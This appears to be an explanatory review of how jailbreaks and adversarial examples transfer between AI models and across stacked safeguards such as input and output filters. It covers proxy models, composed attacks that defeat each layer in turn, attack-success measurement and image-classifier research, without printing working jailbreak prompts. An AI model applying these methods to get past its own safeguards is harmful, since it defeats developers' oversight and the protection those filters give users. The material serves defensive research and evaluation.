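# How Adversarial Attacks and Jailbreaks Transfer Across AI Models and Safeguard Layers

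## Models, filters and what it means for an attack to transfer

An adversarial attack on an AI model is an input designed to make the model fail. Researchers first studied such attacks on classifiers, which are programs, such as spam filters and image recognisers, that sort inputs into categories. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the model misclassify it. With language models, the usual attack is a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give harmful help that its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks are ordinary prose, such as a role-play. Others end the request with an adversarial suffix, a string that stops the model from refusing and is usually found by optimisation.

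An attack built against one model often works on a second model that the attacker didn't use to build it. This is called transfer, and it lets an attacker practise in private on a freely downloadable model before attacking a commercial one. Transfer also matters within a single product. Developers now put several safeguards around one model, so it matters whether an input that fools one safeguard tends to fool the next.

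### One request and the layers in its way

Suppose a person asks a chatbot for practical help making a weapon, and the developer has put two filters around the model. Each filter is a separate classifier that scores text for harmfulness.

The request first reaches the input filter, which receives only the user's words. If the filter's score reaches a set threshold, the system blocks the request before the model processes it. Otherwise the request goes to the model. Refusal training has adjusted the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that it tends to decline requests of this kind. This defence has no separate score or threshold, because the same weights produce both refusals and answers. If the model answers, the output filter scores the answer. An output filter in the strict sense receives only the answer, not the request.

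Each of these defences is a safeguard layer, and engineers call the whole arrangement defence in depth. McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025), in *STACK*, write the two filters as a rule. For a request *q*, a model *m*, filters *f*<sub>q</sub> and *f*<sub>r</sub>, and thresholds *t*<sub>q</sub> and *t*<sub>r</sub>, the user receives the answer *m*(*q*) only when

*f*<sub>q</sub>(*q*) < *t*<sub>q</sub> and *f*<sub>r</sub>(*m*(*q*)) < *t*<sub>r</sub>.

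In every other case the user gets an empty reply. The design is appealing because an attack needs a single input that satisfies both conditions and also gets a harmful answer out of the model in between. Lower thresholds make that harder, but they also block more people who asked for nothing harmful.

Constitutional Classifiers, a defence developed by the AI company Anthropic, has this structure. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes an output filter that scores only the answer, while the model is still producing it, and an input filter that reads only the request and can catch requests designed to get something past the output filter. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor system that replaces the input filter with an exchange filter, which reads the request and the answer together. It scores the request alone at first, then keeps scoring the answer in context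 as it grows. The reason for the change is that an answer in code words or metaphor can look innocent by itself but much less so beside the request.

Some safeguards do not work on text at all. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's representation of a text, the list of numbers by which the model encodes it at a given internal layer. (An internal layer is a step in the model's own calculation, and has nothing to do with safeguard layers.)

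### What the attacker can see

An attacker builds an attack on the source model and then tries it on a different model, called the target model. An attack built without using the target model transfers if it succeeds on that model.

Attackers usually have better access to the source than to the target. With white-box access they see the weights, so they can calculate how a small change to the input would shift the output. With black-box access they see only outputs. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines the white-box attacker more broadly, as someone who also knows the training data and the design, and calls everything in between "grey-box". It describes a typical transfer attack as one in which the attacker trains a substitute model, builds a white-box attack on it, and then uses that attack on a black-box target.

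Such a substitute is called a proxy, and it can be a single model or a whole pipeline that the attacker controls. In the transfer setting that McKenzie and colleagues define, the attacker has white-box access to every component of a proxy pipeline and black-box access to the target pipeline as a single unit. They also describe a middle case, which they consider realistic for commercial systems, where the attacker sees no weights but can tell which layer blocked a request. This helps the attacker by showing which part of the input to change.

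Someone who uses such clues is making an adaptive attack, one adjusted in response to how the target or its defence reacts. NIST wants new defences tested against strong adaptive attacks because the field has a history of publishing defences that later attacks broke. A pure transfer attack uses no feedback from the target, so a defence that stops every transferred attack has passed a fairly mild test and may still fail against someone who can try again.

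### Universal, transferable, composed

A universal attack is one reusable attack that works for most requests of a kind. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a UK AI Security Institute researcher, compares it to a recipe that consistently yields accurate harmful information across the many exchanges a harmful project would need, whereas a one-off jailbreak yields a single toxic remark. Security testers care about universal attacks because a one-off is of little use to a serious attacker. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) therefore ranks models by what it would cost to jailbreak each one reliably.

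Universality is the range of requests an attack works on, while transfer is the range of models it works on, and neither implies the other. An attack could unlock one chatbot for every question about weapons and fail on all other chatbots. A particular wording of a single question could also work on ten models but be useless for any other question.

A composed attack is an input assembled from parts, each of which defeats a different layer. One part gets the request past the input filter, another overcomes the refusal training, and another gets the answer past the output filter. Each part only has to work on one layer without interfering with the other parts, so a composed attack that beats the whole stack is not evidence that the layers share a weakness. A single trick that passes every layer unaided is much better evidence of one. Making the layers less alike should help defenders against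 a single trick, but it may do little against an attacker who targets each layer separately.

The properties can also occur together. For example, an attacker might use a proxy to search for a part that defeats an input filter regardless of the request, then include that part in a composed attack on someone else's system. The part would be universal, and if it worked on the new system, it would also have transferred.

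The word "transfer" is also ambiguous. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, distinguish an attack instance, which turns one request into one altered prompt, from an attack method, the procedure that produces such instances. In exact transfer, the same instance works on the target unchanged. In technique transfer, the same kind of trick works, but only in a new wording. Suppose a role-play text defeats model A. If the same text works on model B, that is exact transfer. If that text fails on model B but a different role-play works, only the technique has transferred.

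If the attacker found the second text by trial and error on B, Chouldechova and colleagues would class it as a direct attack on B, since only an idea carried over from A. A table that shows one family of jailbreaks succeeding on ten models can therefore come from ten separate direct attacks. Such a table is good evidence that the models have a similar weakness, but poor evidence that a leaked prompt that works on one of them will work on the rest. The difference matters to defenders because a list of known attack prompts can stop exact transfer but will miss a reworded prompt.

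### How a success gets counted

Nearly all the evidence on transfer is reported as an attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as scored by a stated judge. The judge may be a person, a list of phrases or another model. The rate usually counts requests rather than attempts, so a request tried fifty times counts as a success if any one of those attempts succeeds.

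The judge has to compare the answer with the original request. An attacker may disguise a question so heavily that the model gives a harmless answer to the disguised version, so McKenzie and colleagues score every answer against the undisguised question. A baseline is also necessary, because models answer some "harmful" requests without any attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) sends each system both the plain request and the altered one, and reports the difference in the system's rate of safe answers between the two.

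**The judge.** The crudest judge searches an answer for stock refusal phrases and counts the attack as a success if it finds none. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compared several automated judges with human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, phrase matching scored answers 0.48 higher than humans did on average, and its ranking of 17 jailbreaks was, if anything, the reverse of the human ranking (rank correlation −0.39). The paper's explanation is that jailbreaks that get past refusal training tend to make the model less capable, so it stops refusing but gives a vague or useless answer.

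The judge they propose instead is a language model with a rubric. It decides whether the answer is a refusal, rates how specific and how convincing it is from 1 to 5, and rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer that is neither specific nor convincing. This judge's scores were only 0.01 higher than the human ratings.

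*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap. The researchers translated 50 harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data and put them to three small open models. Phrase-matching gave a success rate of 96.0%, while a language model following the StrongREJECT rubric gave 2.7%. When the researchers read the answers selected from one of the models, they found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English. Such answers are no help to an attacker, but 2.7% can't be taken as the true rate either, because nobody had validated this version of the rubric judge in that setting. Strictness alone doesn't explain the disagreement between judges. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave a fictional-scenario attack a success rate of zero, while the rubric judge gave it 37.3%.

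The damage to claims about transfer follows from a short formula in Chouldechova and colleagues. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. For one attempt per request, the expected measured rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

If an attack does not transfer at all, α is zero and the measured transfer rate equals the judge's false-positive rate. A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success will therefore detect transfer where there is none. Transferred attacks are probably the worst case for such a judge, because a nonsense string tuned to one model may cause another to give an answer that neither refuses nor helps. The judge's errors can also differ between models. In a worked example from the same paper, two systems that each truly fail half the time have measured failure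 rates of 46% and 60%, even though the judge is 80% accurate on both.

Better judges reduce the problem but don't remove it. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges on the same two sets of human-labelled answers. One set left out refusals, which makes judging harder. On that set, a widely used judge that asks a language model for one overall verdict was right 85.5% of the time, but more than a third of the successes it reported were failures according to the human labels. The best performer, which breaks the request into sub-questions and scores each, wrongly counted 3.9% of the failures as successes. Both test sets came from makers of judges in the comparison, so the ranking should be treated with some caution.

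Researchers must choose a threshold to turn a graded score into a success or a failure. Nguyen and colleagues count any score above 0.5 on the StrongREJECT rubric as a success, while McKenzie and colleagues count only the maximum. An answer rated 4 out of 5 on both scales scores 0.75, so it would be a success in the first study and a failure in the second.

**The number of attempts.** Language models choose their words partly at random, so repeating a request can give a different result. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, 90 attempts will succeed at least once about 60% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which one method scored 89% and another 31%, but the higher score came from choosing among 392 answers per request and the lower from a single answer. They also gave a small Llama 2 model 160 requests with no jailbreak, 50 times each,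 with its randomness set very high. For 83% of the requests, their judge rated at least one attempt a success.

A fair transfer test therefore gives the source and the target the same number of attempts. It also fixes the inputs before any are tried on the target, because an experimenter who tries a hundred transferred prompts on the target and reports the best one has used the target to choose it.

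### The assumption behind the stack

The number that matters for a stack of layers is the joint pass rate, the share of attack inputs that pass every layer. Developers can more easily measure each layer by itself, but multiplying the separate pass rates gives the joint rate only if an input that passes one layer is no more likely than any other input to pass the next.

The assumption can be checked with the conditional pass rate, which is the share of inputs that pass one layer among those that already passed another. Suppose the output filter passes 5% of all attacks when tested without the input filter. If it also passes 5% of the attacks that get past the input filter, the assumption holds for that pair. If it passes 40% of them, the output filter adds far less protection than its own test suggested.

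The attacks that get past an input filter are the better-disguised ones, and the same disguise may also fool later filters. For this reason, McKenzie and colleagues avoided filters that read the request and the answer together, since a jailbreak that fooled the input filter could then reach the later filter directly and fool it too. *Constitutional Classifiers++* chose the opposite because an answer-only filter lacks context, and it used its existing input classifier as the exchange filter without special training. Both choices are reasonable, because reading the request helps a filter interpret the answer but also exposes it to whatever the attacker wrote.

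## Experiments and explanations from image classifiers

Researchers studied whether one input can fool several image classifiers long before anyone wrote a jailbreak. Image classifiers suit this question because each image has a correct label, so nobody needs a judge to decide whether an attack worked, and because the attacker can change each pixel by any amount. This work, mostly from 2013 to 2019, established the basic facts about transfer and produced the main attempts to explain them.

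### The first tests

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every image they tried, and it was usually very hard to see. The natural guess was that such a change exploits an accident of one network's training and so should not fool a second network.

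They checked this with MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. They trained six classifiers: three linear ones, which add up weighted pixel values, two small neural networks, and one built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images. They made adversarial examples for each classifier and fed them to the other five. Examples made on the smaller neural network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time, and those made on the larger fooled the smaller 20.3% of the time. Random noise of a greater average size fooled neither. The most effective examples came from a linear classifier trained with a heavy penalty on large weights. They fooled the two neural networks 47% and 48% of the time, but the changes to the images were also more than twice as large.

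In the next experiment, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training images into two separate halves and trained a network of the same design on each. Examples made with the smallest changes that fooled the source network transferred 5.9% of the time in one direction and 8.2% in the other, while noise of about the same size caused errors just over 2% of the time. When the researchers enlarged the changes from an average of about 0.06 to 0.1, on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1, the rates rose to 43% and 27%. They also trained two networks of different sizes on the *same* half, and with the larger changes, each one's examples fooled the other at least 96% of the time.

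Attacks still transferred between models trained on entirely different images, but they transferred much better when the models shared training images. The smallest changes had low transfer rates partly because a smallest-possible change moves the image only just across the source model's decision boundary, the line where its answer switches from one label to another. If the target model's boundary lies slightly further out, the attack fails.

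### A proxy trained on a company's answers

To use transfer against a commercial service, an attacker needs a source model that resembles the service's model. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, built one using labels the service returned. They uploaded 50,000 MNIST images to MetaMind, a company that trained classifiers for its customers, and got a digit classifier that was about 95% accurate. They could only send it images and see the label it returned for each.

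Playing the attacker, the researchers sent the service 150 digits that it had not trained on and trained a proxy on the labels it returned. They added altered versions of those digits, chosen to show where the proxy's output was most sensitive, and had the service label these too. After six rounds, the proxy classified only 81.2% of test digits correctly, but the service mislabelled 84.24% of the adversarial examples made using the proxy. A second proxy started from 100 digits that the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. It classified just 67% of test digits correctly, but 78.72% of its adversarial examples fooled the service.

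A proxy can therefore classify images poorly and still be useful, provided that its boundaries are roughly where the target's are. It can also be a simpler type of model. Using 800 labels from each service, the researchers trained linear proxies for classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google. Amazon's classifier mislabelled 96.19% of the resulting examples, and Google's mislabelled 88.94%. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) extended the method to several older types of classifier and found that neural networks and linear models could act as proxies for all of them except decision trees, which sort inputs through a series of yes-or-no tests.

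The experiment's conditions favored the attack. The researchers had commissioned the target models themselves for an easy task, and they allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3, a large change that still leaves a digit readable. The experiment also does not fit neatly within the strict definition of transfer, because the attacker made the adversarial examples using only the proxy but had built the proxy from hundreds or thousands of the target's answers.

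Training such a proxy gets more expensive as the target grows. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) estimated that only a handful of companies could imitate GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, this way. Attackers can instead develop their attack on models that others have published and hope that it also works on the target.

### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tried this on a larger scale. They downloaded five networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Three came from the ResNet family, and the others were VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They picked 100 photographs that all five networks labelled correctly, so that existing mistakes would not be counted as successful attacks.

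They also separated two goals that earlier work had mostly treated as one. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the label the attacker chose. Success rates for the two differed enormously. The table gives the range of success rates on networks the attacker had not used, along with the average pixel change on a scale from 0 to 255.

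| Goal | Networks used to make the attack | Average change | Success on an unused network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | One | About 23 | 61–95% |
| Any wrong label | Four | About 17 | 94–100% |
| A chosen wrong label | One | About 23 | 0–4% |
| A chosen wrong label | Four | About 30 | 11–46% |

Random noise of about 23 produced errors on 14% to 33% of the photographs, so the untargeted attacks did much more than degrade the picture. But transfer depended heavily on the size of the change. When Liu and colleagues kept the average change below 2, the attacks still worked every time on the source model, but at most 16% transferred.

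Targeted attacks are harder to transfer because two fooled networks often choose different wrong labels. When an untargeted attack on VGG-16 fooled two of the five networks, they agreed on the wrong label in only 13% to 35% of cases. Enlarging the change to the image did little for targeted attacks made on one network, but making the attacks on four networks at once did help. This method raises the average probability that the four networks give to the chosen label, so it tends to favour changes that affect several networks over those that affect only one.

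Sharing an architecture family mattered less for transfer than one might expect. Adversarial images made on VGG-16 fooled ResNet-50 slightly more often than images made on either of the other ResNets.

Finally, Liu and colleagues submitted images to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service. They did not know its training data or design, and they used none of its answers to build the images. Clarifai returned labels close to the one the researchers had chosen for 18% of the targeted images made on four networks, against 2% of those made on VGG-16 alone. Clarifai used its own set of labels, so the researchers judged by eye which labels were close. Researchers still use the method of attacking several public models together. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) applied it to public models that match pictures to text, and the altered images misled current commercial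 AI models.

### One change for most images

In all these experiments the attacker computed a new change for every image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single change could fool a network on most photographs it was added to. They built it by working through 10,000 ImageNet training images. Whenever the current change failed on an image, they added the smallest extra change that altered the network's label for that image, then trimmed the total so that no pixel value moved by more than 10 out of 255. They tested the result on 50,000 photographs not used in the search.

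The next table shows how often each change altered a network's label, rounded to the nearest percent. Each row names the network the researchers used to compute the change, and each column names the network they tested it on.

| Source | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | VGG-F | CaffeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 79% | 46% | 39% | 40% | 46% | 44% |
| ResNet-152 | 51% | 84% | 47% | 46% | 46% | 46% |
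| VGG-16 | 57% | 63% | 78% | 73% | 63% | 56% |
| VGG-19 | 54% | 58% | 74% | 78% | 64% | 57% |
| VGG-F | 48% | 47% | 42% | 42% | 94% | 72% |
| CaffeNet | 48% | 48% | 40% | 40% | 74% | 93% |

The fooling rate between different networks never fell below 39%, but it varied with the pair and the direction of transfer. The change computed on VGG-19 fooled VGG-F 64% of the time, while the change computed on VGG-F fooled VGG-19 42% of the time. A single change could therefore work on most images and also transfer, though less well, to networks it was not computed on.

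Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found five quite different universal changes for the same network by shuffling the order of the images, so a defender could not rely on blocking just one. Retraining did not help much either. After they trained VGG-F further on images containing universal changes, a new change computed against the retrained network still worked 76.2% of the time. When they repeated the whole process, the rate was 80.0%.

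It was clear by this point that transfer happened, but much less clear why. Szegedy and colleagues had speculated that adversarial examples are extremely rare points that nonetheless lie close to every image, much as there is a fraction close to every number. Their rarity would explain why ordinary testing misses them, but not why two networks should have the same ones. Four later accounts tried to explain this overlap.

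### Linearity

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, started with a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results. If *x* is the list of inputs, *w* the list of weights and *η* the attacker's change, the output becomes

*w* · (*x* + *η*) = *w* · *x* + *w* · *η*.

If an attacker can change each input by at most ε, they can raise the output most by adding ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracting ε from every input with a negative weight. With *n* inputs and a mean absolute weight of *m*, the output rises by ε*mn*. For example, if an image has 10,000 inputs, ε is 0.01 and *m* is 0.02, the output rises by 0.01 × 0.02 × 10,000 = 2.

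On average each input contributes only 0.0002 to that total, but all the contributions have the same sign. If the attacker chose the sign of each change at random, most of the contributions would cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical shift would be about 0.02. This explains why an invisible change can make a classifier fail while random noise of the same size does almost nothing.

Designers build neural networks largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore predicted that an attack designed for a linear model would also work on neural networks. The attack moves every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction raises the loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is. It finds that direction from the gradient, which lists how fast the loss rises as each pixel's value rises.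 On MNIST, a single step of 0.25 per pixel produced error rates of 99.9% for a linear classifier and 89.4% for a neural network.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) summarises a further claim used to explain transfer, that networks trained for the same task all converge towards the best linear classifier for that task. If their weights are similar, a change to the input that fools one network will also fool the others.

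The explanation of transfer depends mostly on that further claim, because the arithmetic shows only that each model is fragile along *some* direction, which need not be the same for two models. Goodfellow and colleagues worked with small images, and Liu and colleagues did not find the similarity in ImageNet networks. Liu and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of each pair of their five networks, which is 1 when two gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The averages were between 0.01 and 0.04.

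*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) also tested the linear explanation. A network built from the usual parts divides the space of possible images into regions and is exactly linear within each one. If the linear explanation were literally true, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper traced the straight line between them and found that they lay in different regions, and that the line crossed more region boundaries than a line in a random direction did. It concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. The result does rule out the strict version, but a surface made of many small flat pieces can still slope steadily in one direction, and the single-step attack needs only the general slope.

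### Shared adversarial subspaces

The linear attack moves an image along one line. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017), Tramèr and colleagues tested how many directions, all at right angles to one another, would each fool the model. These directions span a subspace, and the number of directions is its dimension. For two neural networks trained on MNIST, the adversarial examples that transferred from one to the other formed a 25-dimensional space.

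They argued that two models' adversarial subspaces are more likely to overlap when each has more dimensions. They also found that, along an adversarial direction, the two models' decision boundaries lie at similar distances from the original image, so fooling either model takes a step of about the same length.

Dimension alone can't explain transfer, though. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and two random 25-dimensional subspaces of a 784-dimensional space would almost certainly have no direction in common. If two networks share 25 directions, the overlap must be a result of training.

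Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had found something similar when they recorded, for many images, the direction of the shortest path to one network's decision boundary. Most of these directions lay close to a small subspace. A random direction from a 100-dimensional version of that subspace fooled the network on nearly 38% of new images, compared with 10% for a random direction in the full space. This helps explain how one change can work on so many images, though the experiment involved only one network.

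Liu and colleagues also took one photograph, changed it by varying amounts in two fixed directions, and plotted where each of their five networks stopped giving the right label. The five boundaries lined up well, but VGG-16 also had a small hole close to the original photograph where it gave a wrong label and the other networks did not. Such a hole would explain why the smallest changes so often fail to transfer. A search for the nearest error on VGG-16 may end in a hole that only VGG-16 has, while a larger change crosses the outer boundary that all five share.

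The evidence for a low-dimensional space is weaker on harder images. *PubDef* (2023), which presents a defence against attacks made on public models, used many source models to make 264 adversarial versions of a single image and checked whether a few directions accounted for most of the variation. It showed the result for three images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It found some evidence of a low-dimensional space, but only for source models trained to resist attack.

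A shared subspace describes transfer more than it explains it, since it leaves open why training produces the overlap. The overlap isn't guaranteed either. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, reports that Tramèr and colleagues found a counter-example to the hypothesis that any two accurate but fragile models share adversarial examples, and concluded that transfer may not be an inherent property of neural networks. Defenders have since tried to exploit this by training groups of models to fail in different ways.

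### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that models are vulnerable to adversarial examples because of features in the data. It defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number. With two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if *y* × *f*(*x*) is positive on average, so that its sign tends to match the label. It is robustly useful if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed small change to each image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is predictive but fragile. The shape of a dog's ears is probably robust, while a faint texture that is more common in dog photographs may not be.

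On this view, an adversarial change adds a little of the fragile evidence for the wrong class. The evidence is real, in the sense that it does predict the class in ordinary photographs, but people cannot see it. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by training a classifier on nothing else:

1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They took each training image, for example a dog, chose another class, for example cat, and altered the pixels slightly until the classifier answered "cat".
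3. They stored the altered image with the label "cat". To a person, the new collection looked like a set of normal photographs with the wrong labels.
4. They trained a new classifier from scratch on the mislabelled collection alone.
5. They tested the new classifier on ordinary, unaltered photographs with the correct labels.

The new classifier labelled about 63% of the ordinary photographs correctly, when guessing would give 10%, which suggests that the adversarial changes carried useful information. In a stricter version, the researchers always chose the next class in a fixed order, so that every dog got the same wrong label. A classifier that learned from the visible animal would have given dogs that wrong label in the final test and scored close to zero. The new classifier still got about 44% right, so the useful information must have been in the changes.

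On this account, attacks transfer because two networks trained on similar photographs have the same fragile patterns available to them, and both tend to use patterns that improve their accuracy. This fits the experiment with two halves of MNIST, which shared no images but came from the same source. Ilyas and colleagues also found direct evidence for the link between shared patterns and transfer by comparing several network designs. The designs that learned most from the mislabelled images were also the most easily fooled by attacks transferred from the original network.

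The explanation doesn't cover every adversarial example. Liu and colleagues made changes of less than 2 per pixel that always fooled the source network and hardly ever fooled others. If those changes contained real evidence about the wrong class, they should have fooled other networks more often. It seems more likely that some adversarial examples exploit features of the data, which lets them transfer, while others exploit oddities of one network.

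Fragile features may not be necessary for transfer. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that attacks made on adversarially trained image models transferred more widely than attacks made on standard ones. This is surprising because adversarial training, in which developers train a model on adversarial examples with the correct labels, should push the model away from fragile patterns and so make it a poor source of attacks on ordinary models. The paper's explanation is that the standard models relied on small, localised details, while the adversarially trained ones relied on broader and more meaningful parts of the image, which other models also use. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, one of the images altered for the paper's attacks contains a visible figure resembling Elon Musk holding a cigarette, along with legible fragments of words, so the change is partly a picture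 of what the attacker wants the model to see.

Older results on adversarial training are less alarming for defenders. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) reports that attacks transferred less well between two adversarially trained networks than between two ordinary ones, and even less well between larger networks. This is at least partly compatible with the newer results, because an adversarially trained model can be both a good source of transferable attacks and a hard target. Goodfellow and colleagues saw a hint of this in 2014, when examples made on their adversarially trained network fooled the original network 40.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% in the other direction.

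### Gradient alignment

The fourth account gives up on describing what models have learned and predicts transfer from quantities that a researcher can measure. Let *L* be the target's loss on an image *x*, and let *g*<sub>T</sub> and *g*<sub>S</sub> be the gradients of the target's and the source's loss at that image. The attacker knows only *g*<sub>S</sub>, so they take a step of length ε along it:

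*δ* = ε × *g*<sub>S</sub> / ‖*g*<sub>S</sub>‖,

where the double bars mean the length, or norm, of a list of numbers. For a small step, the loss changes by approximately the gradient times the step:

*L*(*x* + *δ*) − *L*(*x*) ≈ *g*<sub>T</sub> · *δ* = ε × (*g*<sub>T</sub> · *g*<sub>S</sub>) / ‖*g*<sub>S</sub>‖.

The product *g*<sub>T</sub> · *g*<sub>S</sub> equals ‖*g*<sub>T</sub>‖ × ‖*g*<sub>S</sub>‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two gradients. The source's norm cancels, leaving

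rise in the target's loss ≈ ε × ‖*g*<sub>T</sub>‖ × cos θ.

With a step of 0.5, a target gradient norm of 4 and a cosine of 0.3, the rise is 0.5 × 4 × 0.3 = 0.6. An attacker who could see the target's own gradient would have a cosine of 1 and get a rise of 2.0. Under this approximation, the attack has no effect at a cosine of zero, and at a negative cosine it makes the target more confident of the right answer.

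Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2019), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, built their explanation on this rule. An attack may transfer because the target is sensitive in general, with a large gradient norm, or because it resembles the source, with a high cosine. They added a third factor, the variability of the source's loss. If the source's loss surface is jagged, its gradient depends on accidents of training and is a poor guide to other models' gradients. In their experiments with handwritten digits and a detector of malicious Android apps, complex models with weakly constrained weights tended to be easier targets, and simpler, smoother models were often better sources. That may be part of the reason linear proxies worked so well for Papernot and colleagues, who had also reported that their proxies' gradients were correlated with the targets'.

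The near-right angles that Liu and colleagues measured are a less serious problem for this account than they appear. The average cosines were between 0.01 and 0.04, so the rule gives a transferred step at most 4% of the effect of a direct one, and yet most of their untargeted attacks transferred. But those cosines are about four to fifteen times the typical size for two random directions in the networks' input space. The usual input has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers, and in a space that large the typical size is about 0.0026.

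The steps were also very long. An average change of 23 across 150,528 numbers has a total length of about 9,000. At a cosine of 0.01, that moves the image about 90 units along the target's own gradient, and at 0.04, about 360. Figures from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues for similar networks imply that a direct attack on a typical image needs only about 50. For the small changes, of about 1.25 per pixel, the same calculation gives 5 to 19 units, well short of 50, and those attacks did mostly fail on other networks. Neither paper makes this calculation, and it is only a rough check because it treats a curved surface as flat over a long distance. Still, it suggests that weak alignment can be enough for an attack to transfer when the attacker may make large changes.

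The rule fails where the target's gradient is misleading. Papernot and colleagues adversarially trained a digit classifier against changes of 0.15 and then attacked it with changes of 0.4. An attack that used the classifier's own gradient succeeded 43.29% of the time, while one transferred from a proxy succeeded 71.25% of the time. Under the rule, no attack should do better than one that uses the target's own gradient. The training had probably flattened the loss close to the training images without moving the boundary very far. The classifier's gradient near those images was then little use for finding an attack, but the proxy's loss was not flattened in this way, so its gradient still worked. Papernot and colleagues called this gradient masking. When they trained the classifier against changes of 0.3 instead, the transferred attack's success rate fell to 10.30%. A defender who tests only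 with the model's own gradients could therefore conclude that a weakness has been fixed when it has only been masked.

A more recent result makes it doubtful that a single number can describe how similar two models are for an attacker's purposes. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) studied classifiers that detect AI-generated or manipulated faces. Transfer depended more on whether the two detectors had the same underlying network design with one attack method, and more on whether they had the same pretraining and training data with another. A low transfer rate may only mean that the defender tested a poorly matched source model, and the paper warns against treating it as evidence that the target is robust.

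The four accounts are more compatible than their history suggests. *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) notes that explanations from high dimension and from local linearity are not necessarily exclusive, and the same is true of the four accounts more generally. Linearity explains why small changes can have large effects, shared features give a reason for two models to respond to the same change, and the cosine measures how similarly they respond at a given image. The feature account comes closest to identifying a cause, because the others assume that models are similar without explaining why.

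### From pixels to words

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. An attacker can replace one token with another but can't change a token by 1%, and people notice replaced words much more easily than slightly altered pixels. So the most distinctive part of the linear account, that thousands of invisible changes add up, doesn't apply to text. A weaker version may apply, since the effects of many replacements could add up in a long text.

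The first-order rule needs rewriting. A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. If the attacker replaces token *a* with token *b*, the target's loss changes by approximately

*g*<sub>T</sub> · (*e*<sub>b</sub> − *e*<sub>a</sub>),

where *e*<sub>a</sub> and *e*<sub>b</sub> are the target's embeddings of the two tokens and *g*<sub>T</sub> is now the gradient with respect to the embedding at that position. The attacker can only jump from one embedding to another, and the jump may be too long for the approximation to be accurate. There is a worse difficulty in comparing models. Two image classifiers can take in the same pixels, but two language models may have different token lists and embeddings of different lengths, in which case the angle between their gradients isn't even defined. A researcher could check instead whether replacements that raise one model's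 loss also tend to raise the other's. Discrete inputs are not fatal to the basic idea: the Android malware detector that Demontis and colleagues attacked also worked on discrete inputs, a list of properties that an app either has or lacks.

Shared subspaces of inputs have the same problem, since texts don't form a continuous space to move through. Shared subspaces make more sense inside the model, where representations are continuous, which is why work on language models tends to compare representations.

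The idea of predictive but fragile features carries over most easily to language models, because it requires only that models trained on similar data learn the same useful but unreliable patterns. Language models learn from heavily overlapping collections of text, and developers often train them to refuse using similar examples, so they probably share some of these patterns. The relabelling experiment used photographs, so it does not prove this for text, and a jailbreak may work for reasons unrelated to fragile statistical patterns, such as a conflict between following instructions and refusing.

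A jailbreak resembles a targeted attack on an image classifier more than an untargeted one, because it has to obtain a particular kind of answer. If the comparison holds, an attack optimised on one language model should seldom transfer to others, and optimising it on several models at once should make it transfer more often.

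## Optimised suffixes and images tested on language models

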